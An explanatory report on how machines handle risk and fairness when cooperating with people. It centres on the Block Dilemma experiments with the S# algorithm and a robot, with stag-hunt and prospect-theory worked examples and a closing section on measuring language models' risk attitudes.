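# Human-like or efficient: how machines should handle risk and fairness when they cooperate with people

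## The design question and the terms it uses

Human–machine cooperation is the study of tasks in which a person and a machine both make choices, and the result for each depends on what the other does. It draws on game theory, experimental economics and robotics. One practical question is how much a machine should behave like a person.

Two traders share a market pitch divided by a painted line. A trader who stays on their own half earns $60 a day whatever the other does. They can both earn more by taking turns. One trader steps aside and sells from a barrow for $20 while the other uses the whole pitch and earns $160, and the next day they swap. Each then averages $90 a day, 50% more than under the safe split. But whoever steps aside first gives up $40 that day, and the other trader may never return the favour.

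If a program makes one trader's choices, it could keep to its half, as many people would with a stranger they cannot talk to, or it could try turn-taking, which yields more but which the other person may distrust. The design question is whether a machine in this position should treat risk and fairness as people typically do or pursue the plan with the highest payoff, even when that plan needs trust or divides the gains in a way the partner resents. Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, had people and a robot play the Block Dilemma, a game with roughly this structure. When the players could not talk, pairs of people settled on the safe shares, pairs of machines often arrived at turn-taking, and a person playing with a machine frequently got neither.

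### The terms

The market pitch is a *cooperative task*: each party's result depends on what both do, and both can gain by coordinating, even if their interests partly differ. Their interests may be nearly the same, as when two people carry a sofa downstairs, or further apart, as when two drivers head for the same gap in traffic. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who would make room for a car that has to cross several lanes, but only if that car moves along and does not stay in front. Both could gain, but the lack of an enforceable promise stands in the way. Here, "cooperate" implies nothing about motives. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) uses the word for actions that support a joint outcome, which a machine can perform without feeling obliged to anyone.

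In a *repeated game*, the same parties face the same choice many times, so each can respond to what the other did before. For example, flatmates who share the washing-up decide every evening whether to do their part.

A *payoff* is a number for what a result is worth to one party, such as dollars received or minutes saved. When the result is uncertain, the *expected payoff* is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A shortcut that takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 50 minutes on the fifth averages 26 minutes, so it has a higher expected payoff than a main road that always takes 30.

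The same calculation works for the market. Suppose the trader who steps aside thinks there is a 50% chance that the neighbour will return the favour tomorrow, and will go back to their own half if the neighbour does not. Over two days, stepping aside has an expected payoff of 20 + ½ × 160 + ½ × 60 = $130, against a sure $120 for staying put. The break-even probability is 40%. Over ten days it falls to about 12% (assuming that a neighbour who will fail to return the favour at some point does so at the first chance), because the possible loss is still $40 while the possible gain has grown from $60 to $300. Repetition matters so much in what follows because a long enough series can make it worth cooperating with a partner who probably won't reciprocate.

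*Efficiency* is the size of the parties' total or average payoff. Taking turns is more efficient than the safe split because it earns the two traders a combined $180 a day instead of $120. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if nobody can gain without someone else losing. If two children each hold the sandwich the other would prefer, the outcome is not Pareto-efficient, because both would gain by swapping.

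*Strategic risk* is the risk of a bad result because a partner may not do their part. A cyclist takes this risk when she crosses a junction because a driver waved her through. Rain on market day is not a strategic risk, because no partner causes it. *Risk attitude* is an agent's willingness to give up expected payoff for certainty. Someone who takes $45 over a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing gives up $5 of expected payoff and is risk-averse, whereas a risk-neutral agent gives up nothing. The trader who never leaves their half may doubt the neighbour, or may trust the neighbour fairly well and still dislike the gamble, and an observer can't tell which from the trader's behaviour alone.

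*Fairness* concerns whether the parties find the division of the gains acceptable. Equal shares are the usual standard, but not the only one. A diner who ate only soup may think it unfair to split the bill evenly. Economists call a dislike of receiving less, or more, than one's partner *inequity aversion*. An outcome can be efficient without being fair. If one trader took the whole pitch every day and the other always got the barrow, the total would still be $180 and the outcome would still be Pareto-efficient.

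The *machine penalty* is the drop in people's cooperation when they know that their partner is a machine. For example, a motorist might let other drivers out of a side road but not a driverless taxi. Yasseri and colleagues call the penalty a recurrent finding and cite evidence that people feel less guilt about exploiting a machine. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a similar effect in bargaining. In the study, 2,234 people played in groups of three that had 12 points to divide, and any two players could close a deal. The screen presented some players as AI, and in mixed groups those players earned about 18% less per round. All the players were human, so machine behaviour cannot explain the gap.

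The penalty does not turn up everywhere. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let people chat before every round with either a language model or another person, and found cooperation with the model about 8 percentage points higher, if anything. (That difference was only marginally significant, so "no lower" is the safer reading.)

### Copying, adapting and leading

Whiting and colleagues conclude that "machine behavior should better align with human behavior". That phrase covers at least three designs, which would behave differently on the market.

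*Copying* means designing a machine to act as a person would in its place. The machine follows human-typical behaviour, which is what most people do in the task. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) made such a machine player for an experiment on sharing. They trained a classifier on the choices of human players, then had it predict what an invented person with plausible personal characteristics would choose. On the market, if most people who cannot talk keep to their own half, the copy does too. Both sides earn $60 a day and nobody feels cheated. But they miss another $60 a day between them, even when the neighbour would gladly have taken turns, because what most people do is an imperfect guide to what one partner does or wants.

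*Adapting* means designing a machine to predict its partner's behaviour and choose the action that works best given that prediction. The machine can predict human caution without being cautious itself. Stanford AI Lab describes robots with a "Risk-Aware" model of people, based on the observation that people facing uncertainty tend to choose the risk-averse option even though its expected outcome is worse. An adapting program on the market would estimate the chance that the neighbour returns a favour, step aside if the estimate exceeded the break-even figure, and otherwise stay put. It would often behave just like a copy beside a typically cautious neighbour, and the two designs would act differently only when the neighbour was unusual.

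Adapting to a partner can mean taking advantage of them. A program that counted only its own takings would occupy the whole pitch every day if its neighbour were too timid to object, because that works best with such a partner. The idea of adapting does not rule this out, so any restraint has to come from how "best" is defined.

*Leading* means designing a machine to hold to a more efficient plan and help its partner join it. The program might announce that the neighbour can have the whole pitch today and that it will take its own turn tomorrow. It might then step aside first, so that it bears the strategic risk, go back to its half if the neighbour does not reciprocate, and make the offer again later. The help is essential to the definition. S#, the learning algorithm that Whiting and colleagues gave their robot, tries high-payoff strategies first and can state its plans in words. It comes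 close to leading when it does state them, because otherwise its partner would see no reason for it to pass up the safe split.

Whiting and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to model people in detail and compute the best response, which this report calls adapting. The other is to keep the machine's ability to find efficient plans while making those plans easier for people to accept, which this report calls leading. Neither remedy is copying, although a reader who took "align with human behavior" at face value would probably have expected it.

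### Why people and algorithms come apart

The choice between these designs matters because people and algorithms choose on different grounds. Designers usually build machines to maximise expected utility, which in games for money is close to expected payoff. Whiting and colleagues therefore expect other algorithms of this type to have the same trouble as S#. People consider expected payoff too, but they also weigh how bad a bad outcome would be and whether the other side is getting too much. In a ten-day market, a payoff maximiser steps aside for any neighbour with more than a 12% chance of reciprocating, but many human traders would want much better odds.

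Maximising one's *own* expected payoff is different from maximising efficiency, and the two goals diverge exactly where fairness becomes an issue. A program that counts only its owner's takings ranks permanent possession of the pitch, at $160 a day, above taking turns, at $90. It takes turns only when the neighbour will not accept a worse deal.

Large language models fit this picture less well. They learn from human text, and they have no score to maximise unless somebody writes a payoff into their instructions. But they do not simply reproduce human choices. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, when dividing goods, models mostly returned Pareto-efficient allocations even when these were very unequal, unlike the human respondents. The models often returned divisions in which nobody would envy another's share, but many of those were also efficient, so they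 are weak evidence of a separate concern for fairness. Strictly equal divisions were rare. In repeated play, however, GPT-5.2, the model in the Anwar and Georgalos experiment, opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten series of rounds and rarely defected first, which fits poorly with the idea of a ruthless maximiser of its own points.

### Whose payoff the machine serves

So far the program on the market has had takings of its own to look after. Much depends on whether that is so.

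Some machines act only for their partner, such as a robot that helps a patient to dress. The two have no gains to divide, so most questions of fairness between them do not arise. A program that served only the neighbour, for example, would step aside every day and let the neighbour have the $160. The designer must still decide how the machine should handle risk. If the partner prefers a sure $120 to a gamble with an expected payoff of $130, the designer needs some reason to make the machine override that preference.

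A machine can also act for a third party. Dafoe and colleagues expect that machine agents will often work on behalf of particular people while affecting others. If the program represents the absent second trader, that trader loses $40 each time the program steps aside and gets nothing back. When the machine is generous or leads by going first, it does so with somebody else's money. In many laboratory games, by contrast, the machine's only stake is a score that guides its choices, and no one may ever receive the money.

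People share more with a machine when another person receives its earnings. von Schenk and colleagues asked participants to choose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and a partner, and varied who would receive the partner's earnings. The rate of sharing was about 30% when the partner was another person. It was about 24% when the partner was a machine whose earnings went to its programmer or to an uninvolved participant, 13% when the machine kept the earnings, and 9% when nobody got them. The researchers also estimated inequity aversion and found that participants disliked earning less than a machine about as much as earning less than a person, regardless of where the machine's earnings went. But they minded earning more than a machine only if a person would receive its earnings.

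Participants who were told nothing about the earnings shared at about 14%, much as if the machine kept the money. The result matters for other research because 132 of the 160 earlier studies that von Schenk and colleagues examined gave no such information. A good part of what the literature records as people's attitude to machines may be their attitude to a partner that, as far as they can tell, has nothing to gain or lose.

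A human beneficiary does not always help, however. Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the supposed AI players were autonomous agents and others that they were delegates acting for a human. The earnings gap was £0.160 per round under the first description and £0.148 under the second, almost no improvement, although the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a modest one. The tasks may explain why this result differs from that of the sharing experiment. There, the partner could not compete for the money at the moment of choice, so the decision tested generosity. Three players bargaining over 12 points all have reason to press for what they can get, whoever the other players are or represent.

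### Four kinds of machine

The evidence concerns game-playing algorithms such as S#, robots that sit across a table from a person, vehicles, and agents built on large language models. Pooling the results is mostly unwise, because an algorithm that starts from high-payoff strategies and a language model that opens by cooperating present a human partner with different problems, and a finding about one could easily reverse with the other. The machine's role also varies. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and others in which pairs of people drove robotic vehicles by remote control, with automatic help in braking or steering. The machine affected how each person drove, but each driver's partner was still a person.

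Games that are all described as cooperation can require different things of the players. Anwar and Georgalos used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 30 points each if both cooperate and 17 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 37 and the other player gets nothing. Taking turns at the 37 would average only 18.5 points each per round, so the most efficient plan is for both to cooperate every time and split the points equally. Nobody has to accept the small share first and wait, as a trader on the market pitch does. High cooperation in that game shows that people will trust a language model to keep to an equal bargain, which requires less trust than relying on it to give back the next turn. Traffic differs from the market case because two cars at a junction will probably never meet again, so the driver who gives way cannot count on having a next turn.

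## The Block Dilemma experiments with people and a robot

In December 2020 Whiting and colleagues published four studies that raised the problem of risk and fairness in machine partners. All four used a game called the Block Dilemma. People played it with people, programs with programs, people with a robot, and finally people with a program they thought was a person.

### The rules and two ways to cooperate

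Two players share nine blocks that differ in shape and colour, and each block carries a number. The players take blocks in turn, player 1 always first, until both hold three. Three blocks make a valid set if they all have the same colour, all have the same shape, or have nothing in common. A player with a valid set earns the sum of the numbers on their blocks in US cents. A player without one loses a quarter of that sum, so blocks that add up to 80 cost their holder 20 cents. Each round starts with all nine blocks again. Each pair played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be.

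*Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, 2015) had used the game before, and an early version scored in points shows the trade-off. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) describes one round in which both players get 18 points, and another in which one player gets 40 and the other 10. The player who gets 40 takes all the squares, which leaves the triangles for the partner. If the players swap places every round, each averages 25 points, compared with 18 if they score equally each time.

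Whiting and colleagues call the modest equal outcome *Aloof Cooperation*, because the players must coordinate their choices but otherwise need little interaction. Taking turns at the squares and triangles is *Efficient Cooperation*. One player taking the squares round after round counts as bullying, and a round in which both players lose money counts as a fight.

The modest outcome of 18 points each is easier to reach because it is an equilibrium of a single round, as Crandall (2014) notes in *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*. Neither player can gain by choosing differently if the other does not. Taking turns lacks this stability, since the player who accepts the triangles gets 8 points less than under the safe plan and can only hope for 40 in the next round. Over two rounds, accepting the triangles first gives a higher expected score if the chance that the partner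 reciprocates is above 36%, provided that a partner who does not reciprocate goes back to the safe plan. If that partner takes the squares again, the break-even chance rises to 53%.

Aloof Cooperation carries less strategic risk than taking turns, but it still needs a partner who goes along with it. A trader on the market pitch could always retreat to their own half, whereas in this game a partner can ruin a player's set by taking a single block. One program that Crandall tried in the game chose its blocks purely to limit the worst that a partner could do to it, and it averaged only 5.77 points a round. So no player can secure 18 points alone.

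### How S# chooses a strategy

The robot and the programs in these studies used the learning algorithm S#. Fifteen rounds is very little time for an algorithm to learn, and Oudah and colleagues say that random exploration and slow learning had kept robots from learning while they worked with people. S# avoids both problems by starting with a short list of complete strategies and learning only which one to use. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure.

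Before the first round, S# works out its candidate strategies from the rules of the game. To find possible bargains, it puts a weight ω between 0 and 1 on its own payoff and 1 − ω on its partner's, computes the joint plan with the highest weighted sum, and repeats this for other weights. It also considers alternating between two such plans. In the points version of the Block Dilemma, a high ω produces a plan in which S# always gets the squares, a low ω produces one in which its partner always gets them, and alternating between the two gives both players 25. S# never finds the safe plan this way, because that plan's weighted sum is 18 for every ω and one of the two unequal plans always scores at least 25.

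S# builds two strategies from each of five bargains. The first plays S#'s part in the bargain. The second also threatens a partner who breaks the bargain with low payoffs until the breach is no longer profitable. S# has three other strategies. One guards against the worst case, one tries to make breaches unprofitable before they happen, and one records the partner's behaviour and plays the best response to it. Whiting and colleagues report that this best-response strategy typically settles on Aloof Cooperation, which is how S# comes to include the safe plan.

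S# then has to choose. Each strategy has a *potential*, ρ, which is the average payoff per round that it could bring if the partner played along. S# also keeps an *aspiration level*, α, which is the average payoff that it currently treats as achievable. It strikes out every strategy whose potential falls short of the aspiration:

E(t) = { eⱼ ∈ E : ρⱼ(t) ≥ α(t) }

Here E is the full list of strategies eⱼ, and E(t) is what remains of it in round t. S# picks one of the remaining strategies, follows it for m rounds, and moves its aspiration towards what it actually earned:

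α(t + m) = λᵐ α(t) + (1 − λᵐ) R

R is the average payoff over those m rounds. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old aspiration carries over each round.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the filter affects a cautious partner. Suppose S# starts with an aspiration of 1.10, the safe plan is worth 0.80 a round, every round ends in a fight that yields −0.10, and λ is 0.95 with an update after each round. After the first fight the aspiration is 0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × (−0.10) = 1.04. After the next five it is 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.78. S# therefore fights for six of the 15 rounds before its aspiration falls below 0.80 and it considers the safe plan, which its partner may have wanted from the start. The wait depends heavily on λ. It is three rounds at 0.90 and 29 at 0.99, which is nearly twice the length of the game.

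Even after six fights the safe plan is only admissible, and S# may well pick something else. Successful bullying also pushes the aspiration back up. If the partner gives way in the seventh round and S# collects 1.50, its aspiration returns to 0.82 and the safe plan drops out again. (There is one exception at the very beginning. By default the version in these studies played its best-response strategy in round 1, so Aloof Cooperation could occur in the first two rounds.)

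When the players can talk, S# announces the strategy it plans to follow. It also narrows the list further to strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal, as long as at least one of them meets the aspiration. A partner who keeps breaking their own proposals gradually loses this influence. Earlier trials had found that such talk made S# a much better partner for people, and Whiting and colleagues wanted to know why it did so poorly when the players couldn't talk.

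### People with people, programs with programs

Study 1 had 20 pairs of people, who took home what they earned. Ten pairs could talk and gesture freely. The other ten sat at a table with blinders that let them see the blocks but not each other's faces.

The silent pairs cooperated in most rounds and seldom bullied. In one typical pair, player 1 took the best set for three rounds, then both players kept to Aloof Cooperation for the remaining twelve. None of the ten silent pairs took turns getting the squares. Turn-taking was common among the pairs who could talk, and four of them did it in every round. Talking pairs earned $1.08 per person per round, compared with $0.67 for silent pairs. Talking pairs also cooperated in more rounds (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would rarely occur by chance if talk had no effect).

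Pairs who could talk were able to discuss their strategy, which the silent pairs could not do. Some players needed help with the arithmetic. In one pair, player 2 immediately suggested alternating between squares and triangles, while player 1 wanted to alternate between red and blue blocks. They settled on the squares after some discussion. In another pair, one player first suggested alternating between red and blue, the partner agreed without checking the sums, and they kept to that plan throughout.

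Other players used talk to deal with a partner who wanted too much. By the end of round 2, one pair had worked out that taking turns with the squares was best. Player 1 then took the squares three times in a row, reasoning that whoever chooses first can always have them. Player 2 wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether retaliation might be a good idea, and retaliated in round 6, so neither player got a valid set. Player 1 let player 2 have the squares in round 7, and they alternated from then on. Player 2 could have retaliated just as easily without talking, but player 1 would have had a harder time working out why.

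Whiting and colleagues describe the silent pairs as having chosen the less risky outcome. This is possible, but a silent player might instead have wanted to take turns and had no way to say so, or might never have noticed that taking turns earned more. The red-and-blue pair failed to notice this even though they could discuss it.

In Study 2, Whiting and colleagues used computer simulations to pair S# with a copy of itself 80 times, and the copies could communicate in half of the pairings. They often reached Efficient Cooperation whether or not they could communicate, though more slowly than people did, and they earned less than people in the early rounds. They hardly ever played Aloof Cooperation. They bullied more than people did, especially when they could not communicate. In one pairing, the second copy took the best set in the first two rounds, the two fought in round 3, and they took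 turns for the remaining twelve rounds.

On this basis, Whiting and colleagues call the machine's behaviour superior to that of people when nobody can talk. This was true between copies of the machine, but a copy is an unusually convenient partner. Unlike a person, it has the same list of bargains, also begins by holding out for a high payoff, and lowers its aspiration by the same rule when both fight.

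### People with a robot

For Study 3, Whiting and colleagues used S# to control a Sawyer robot they named Tibor, which had a pneumatic gripper for picking up blocks and a face on a screen. They varied two kinds of signal independently, giving four conditions. *Strategy signals* were spoken proposals and statements about what Tibor expected its partner to do. *Signals of personal touch* were facial expressions, remarks about feelings, and eyes that followed the person's face and hands. Forty-five people took part, one at a time, and always chose first.

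In every condition, people could speak to Tibor by choosing from a list of phrases, and S# took their proposals into account. This included the silent condition, in which only Tibor did not speak.

With no signals from the robot, people and Tibor cooperated in about 25% of the rounds, and only three of the twelve participants took turns with it for even two rounds in a row. The cooperation rate was more than twice as high in each of the other three conditions. Strategy signals raised both overall cooperation (p = 0.009) and turn-taking (p = 0.003). Personal touch on its own also raised cooperation (p = 0.007), although its effect on turn-taking was less certain (p = 0.061). Tibor's expressions followed the internal state of S#, so a participant who saw it look angry after a fight also learned something about its strategy. This may help explain why its face made a difference, which is a little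 surprising if the obstacle was how people viewed a gamble.

The average earnings per round in Studies 1 and 3 show who gained from talk.

| Pair | Person | Partner | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, free to talk | $1.08 | $1.08 | $2.16 |
| Two people, silent | $0.67 | $0.67 | $1.34 |
| Person and robot, with strategy signals | $0.76 | $1.04 | $1.80 |
| Person and robot, without strategy signals | $0.46 | $0.76 | $1.22 |

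(The last row combines the silent robot with the one that gave only signals of personal touch.) Strategy signals made both parties better off but barely narrowed the gap between them. The robot earned $0.30 more than its partner without the signals and $0.28 more with them. Over all four conditions, the robot made $0.90 a round and the person $0.61, even though the people chose first, which the would-be bully in Study 1 believed was an advantage.

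Most participants in Study 3 found the efficient plan, though usually not at first. Of the 45 people, 36 proposed or accepted Efficient Cooperation at least once. Some could have got the idea from the robot, but 17 of the 23 people whose robot never stated a strategy also brought it up. Only 12 of the 45 opened with it, and 39 also made other proposals, most often some form of Aloof Cooperation. The list of phrases, which the silent pairs in Study 1 didn't have, may have helped. It included "This round, I get the squares", which comes close to suggesting that the squares are worth having and that someone else might get them next time.

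Participants who proposed taking turns did not always succeed in doing so. Among those who discussed taking turns with a robot that gave signals of either kind, 23 of 28 eventually did so. With the silent robot, three of eight did. Whiting and colleagues examined each of the five failures. One participant proposed taking turns and tried to, but the robot tried to bully them instead. Two proposed it but would not let the robot have the squares when its turn came. One collected a mixed set just when the robot was ready to hand over the squares. The fifth only made the proposal in the last round.

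### People with a disguised program

Unlike the silent pairs in Study 1, the silent robot's partners in Study 3 could see that they were playing a machine and could speak to it, and the robot followed S#. Any of these three differences might have caused the trouble, and the machine penalty was an obvious possible cause.

Study 4 removed two of the differences. Whiting and colleagues repeated the silent condition of Study 1, with blinders, using ten new participants. Player 2 was now a confederate who picked the blocks that S# selected. Neither player could talk, and the participants did not know that an algorithm was selecting Player 2's blocks.

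The results were similar to those with the silent robot. Fights were significantly more common than between silent pairs of people (p = 0.014). Overall cooperation was also lower, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.087). People earned about half as much with the robot or the disguised program as with another person. Their partner earned roughly the same in all three cases, because its gains from frequent bullying offset its losses from fights.

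Whiting and colleagues conclude from this that the difference came more from S#'s strategy than from its being a machine. The conclusion is reasonable, and they acknowledge that the other factors may have contributed. The weak point is the size of the groups, with ten pairs compared against ten from an earlier study. The similarity between the robot and the disguised program rests on visual inspection of the charts, and with only ten disguised pairings and twelve with the silent robot, a moderate machine penalty could easily go unnoticed. Study 4 does establish fairly well that people can end up fighting with S# when they don't know it is a machine.

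### Risk, or a partner that wanted too much

It is harder to say which part of the strategy caused the damage. Whiting and colleagues attribute it to a difference in how people and S# treat risk and fairness, and their title mentions risk. But S# both held out for plans that required trust and tried to get the squares every time, and a cautious and fair-minded person might object to either.

The second habit was common. In 12 of the 22 interactions in which Tibor stated its strategy, it proposed at least once that it should always get all the squares, and it did so 32 times in total. Participants made the equivalent demand in four of the 22. In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) found the same habit in S++, the algorithm that S# extends with speech, when it played Chicken. In that game each player does best by standing firm while the other yields, and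 both do worst if neither yields. Two copies of S++ spent the opening rounds trying to bully each other and turned to the fair solution only after finding that bullying did not work. This sometimes took more than 50 rounds, so a person who plays only 15 may see little besides the bullying.

S# tries permanent bullying because it rates a strategy's potential by its own payoff. In the points version, bullying would earn it 40 points a round, while taking turns would earn it an average of 25. Efficiency doesn't explain the choice, because the pair earns 50 points whenever one player takes the squares and the other the triangles, so permanent bullying is exactly as efficient as taking turns. Whiting and colleagues describe S# as a machine that cares about efficiency, but in this respect it is closer to one that cares about its own payoff.

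There are at least two explanations for why a silent participant contests the squares. They may be unwilling to gamble on the robot returning the favour, or they may think that it has already had more than its share. The earnings data favour the second explanation. The person lost about half of what they would have earned with another person, while the machine lost almost nothing. If excessive caution on one side and ambition on the other had simply wasted the gains, both should have been worse off. The five failures with the silent robot also support the second explanation, though five cases are weak evidence. One came from the robot's bullying and two from people who wanted the squares out of turn. Only the participant who took a mixed set could plausibly have been avoiding risk, and they could equally have misread the robot.

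A third explanation is that people misread the robot, which is likely when it does not signal its strategy. When the robot takes the squares, the person cannot tell whether it is taking its turn or trying to keep them every round. If the person fights back, S# may treat this as breaking an agreement the person never knew about, and punish it. The two may then end up fighting even though both are trying to alternate. This would explain why strategy signals had a large effect even though they only told people what the robot was doing and did not change the payoffs. But the signals also make taking turns less risky, so their effect does not rule out risk as an explanation.

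A simple change would help to separate these explanations. S# could play silent participants with the "always get the squares" strategies removed from its list, so that it held out only for taking turns. If people then cooperated with it, unequal shares would have been the main problem. If they still preferred Aloof Cooperation, risk or misunderstanding would be the more likely explanation. Explaining the plan to both sides beforehand, while leaving the robot free to break it, would help to tell those two apart. Counting rounds would not show whether such caution was a considered preference or a mistake.

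Whiting and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one game with one robot, and that an algorithm other than S# might well produce different results. They expect other maximisers of expected utility to have the same trouble, but this may be too broad. The worked example above depends on an aspiration that starts high and falls slowly, and an algorithm without such an aspiration could reach the safe plan almost at once. Model-based learners that play the best response to what they have seen could do this, since the best-response strategy inside S# tends towards Aloof Cooperation.

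### The two remedies

Adapting, one of the two remedies that Whiting and colleagues propose, would suit a silent Block Dilemma well. With an accurate model of people, the machine would play the safe plan from the start and avoid the six rounds of fighting in the worked example. Whiting and colleagues see two drawbacks. Such a machine may pass up better plans that its partner would have accepted, and accurate models of people remain very hard to build for situations where nobody has yet collected data. The better plans can be worth a lot. In Study 1, people who could talk earned about 60% more than those who could not.

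Study 3 comes closest to testing the other remedy, which is for the machine to lead. The robot's strategy signals raised people's earnings from $0.46 to $0.76 a round, even though it kept asking for the squares. Whiting and colleagues want the machine to weigh fairness and risk along with efficiency, but they don't say how much of its own payoff it should give up to do so. In the Block Dilemma, the first step for S# would be to stop proposing that it always get the best set.

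## Risk: doubt about a partner and dislike of uncertain outcomes

A player who keeps to the safe plan in the Block Dilemma may do so because they doubt the partner or because they dislike the gamble. Moderate evidence that the partner is reliable could persuade a player who only doubts the partner, but one who dislikes gambling needs much stronger evidence, or a smaller loss if the partner proves unreliable.

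### The stag hunt

Game theorists study this problem with the *stag hunt*, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In one version, two players choose between a joint option and a safe one at the same time, without talking. If both choose the joint option, each gets 10 points. A player who chooses it alone gets 0. The safe option gives 7 points whatever the other player does.

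Risk is the only obstacle to choosing the joint option. The option gives both players the same payoff, so neither gets an unfair share. Neither is tempted to cheat, because a player who expects the other to join does best by joining too.

If a player thinks the other will join with probability p, joining has an expected payoff of 10p. A risk-neutral player joins if this is more than 7, which means p must be above 70%.

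A risk-averse player needs more confidence than that. Economists usually describe risk aversion with a *utility function*, which gives the value of each payoff to the player. For a risk-averse player, each extra point adds less value than the last. With square-root utility, 10 points are worth √10 ≈ 3.16 and 7 points are worth √7 ≈ 2.65. This player joins if 3.16p is more than 2.65, so p must be above about 84%.

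When one player of each kind plays the game, each 80% confident that the other will join, the risk-neutral player joins because an expected 8 points is more than a sure 7. For the player with square-root utility, joining has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3.16 = 2.53, the same as a sure 6.4 points. This sure amount is the *certainty equivalent* of joining. Because it is less than 7, this player takes the safe option. The risk-neutral player gets nothing, and the pair's total is 7 points, compared with 14 if both had played safe and 20 if both had joined.

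A risk-neutral machine would therefore do worse with this cautious partner than a copy of the partner would. The machine would bear the whole loss, whereas in the silent Block Dilemma the person bore nearly all of the loss.

An adaptive machine would have to estimate this partner's risk attitude and how much the partner trusts the machine, since the partner's choice depends on both. These estimates can reinforce each other, because a partner who learns that the machine predicts caution has reason to expect it to choose the safe option. Even a risk-neutral partner should then choose it too.

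An experimenter can separate doubt about a partner from dislike of uncertain outcomes by replacing the partner with a lottery. Some players who say they are 80% confident in their partner refuse to join, yet would take an 80% chance of 10 points over a sure 7. A general dislike of gambling can't explain their refusal. Either they are less confident than they say, or they object to depending on another player.

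Both players would join if their confidence rose from 80% to 90%. A better outcome for a player who joins alone could also persuade them both. If that player got 3 points instead of nothing, the risk-neutral player would need only 57% confidence and the player with square-root utility 64%. This change lowers the risk-averse player's threshold more, so the gap between the two thresholds shrinks from 14 percentage points to 7.

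All these thresholds assume that each player counts only their own points, but a machine may have no use for points and care only about the pair's total. If it joins, the total is 20 when the partner joins and 7 when the partner doesn't. If it plays safe, the total is 7 when the partner joins, because the partner then gets nothing, and 14 when the partner also plays safe. Joining therefore gives the higher expected total whenever the probability that the partner joins is above 35%. A machine that serves the pair should join with half the confidence that a risk-neutral machine maximizing its own score would need, even if it is no more willing to take risks.

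### Why the safe option tends to win

Both players joining is an equilibrium, and so is both taking the safe option. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed *risk dominance* as one way to choose between equilibria. In a symmetric game with two options, an option is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to take either. At those odds, joining earns 5 points on average and the safe option earns 7. The safe option is therefore risk-dominant, although both players would do better if both joined.

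If the safe option paid only 4 points, joining would be both risk-dominant and efficient for risk-neutral players, and the designer of a machine would have no conflict to resolve. Joining stops being risk-dominant when the safe option pays 5 points for risk-neutral players, or 2.5 points for players with square-root utility. If the safe payoff is between 2.5 and 5 points and the players know nothing about each other, a risk-neutral machine would start by joining, while a cautious person would start with the safe option.

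Risk dominance also matters for machines that learn by trial and error. If two such algorithms begin by choosing at random, each has a partner that joins about half the time. The safe option then earns more on average, so both are likely to settle on it before they have reached the better outcome often, even if neither is risk-averse. S#, the algorithm in the Block Dilemma experiments, avoids this problem by starting with high aspirations, but those aspirations cause the fights described earlier.

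### How people weigh losses and probabilities

Square-root utility is convenient but leaves out two well-known features of human choice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described both in *prospect theory*, published in 1979 and revised in 1992. In their account, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have. A loss affects them more than an equal gain (*loss aversion*), and they treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are (*probability weighting*).

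The theory's *value function* gives the subjective value v of a gain or loss x. With the median estimates from 1992, it is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve flatten slightly as amounts grow, and the factor of 2.25 makes losing $100 weigh 2.25 times as much as winning $100.

For probabilities, the revised theory replaces p with a decision weight:

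w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For gains, the median estimate of γ was 0.61. At this value, a 5% chance counts as about 13%, a 50% chance as 42%, and an 80% chance as 61%. People with these weights are drawn to long shots and undervalue gains that are likely but not certain.

The stag hunt shows how much each feature could matter.

| Player | Confidence needed to join |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 70% |
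| Square-root utility | 84% |
| Regards the 7 points as already theirs and counts losses 2.25 times | 84% |
| Weights probabilities with γ = 0.61, otherwise risk-neutral | 89% |

Loss aversion matters only if the player thinks of the 7 points as already theirs. Joining then means risking a loss of 7 for a gain of 3. If the player measures everything from zero, no outcome is a loss and 70% confidence is enough. The way a machine describes the choice could therefore change how confident its partner needs to be before joining, even though the payoffs stay the same.

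Probability weighting makes people especially value a guarantee. Raising a partner's reliability from 95% to 100% adds about 21 percentage points of decision weight, while raising it from 60% to 65% adds only 3. A machine that maximises expected payoff values both improvements equally, so it may work on a partial improvement when its human partner would care far more about removing the last doubt.

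These figures come from gambles with stated odds, but people deciding whether to cooperate aren't told the odds that a partner will join. The figures are also medians, and people vary a good deal around them. The table gives a rough idea of how far apart a typical person and a payoff maximiser could be, but it doesn't predict what any particular person will do.

### What language models do with a gamble

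Researchers can measure a machine's risk attitude in the same way as a person's, by offering it gambles that involve no partner. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) did this with current language models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. In their basic task, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in an imaginary game) and a sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. The model faced each of these eleven choices 50 times. The researchers fitted a curve to how often it took the sure tokens and used the curve to find its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it would choose half the time.

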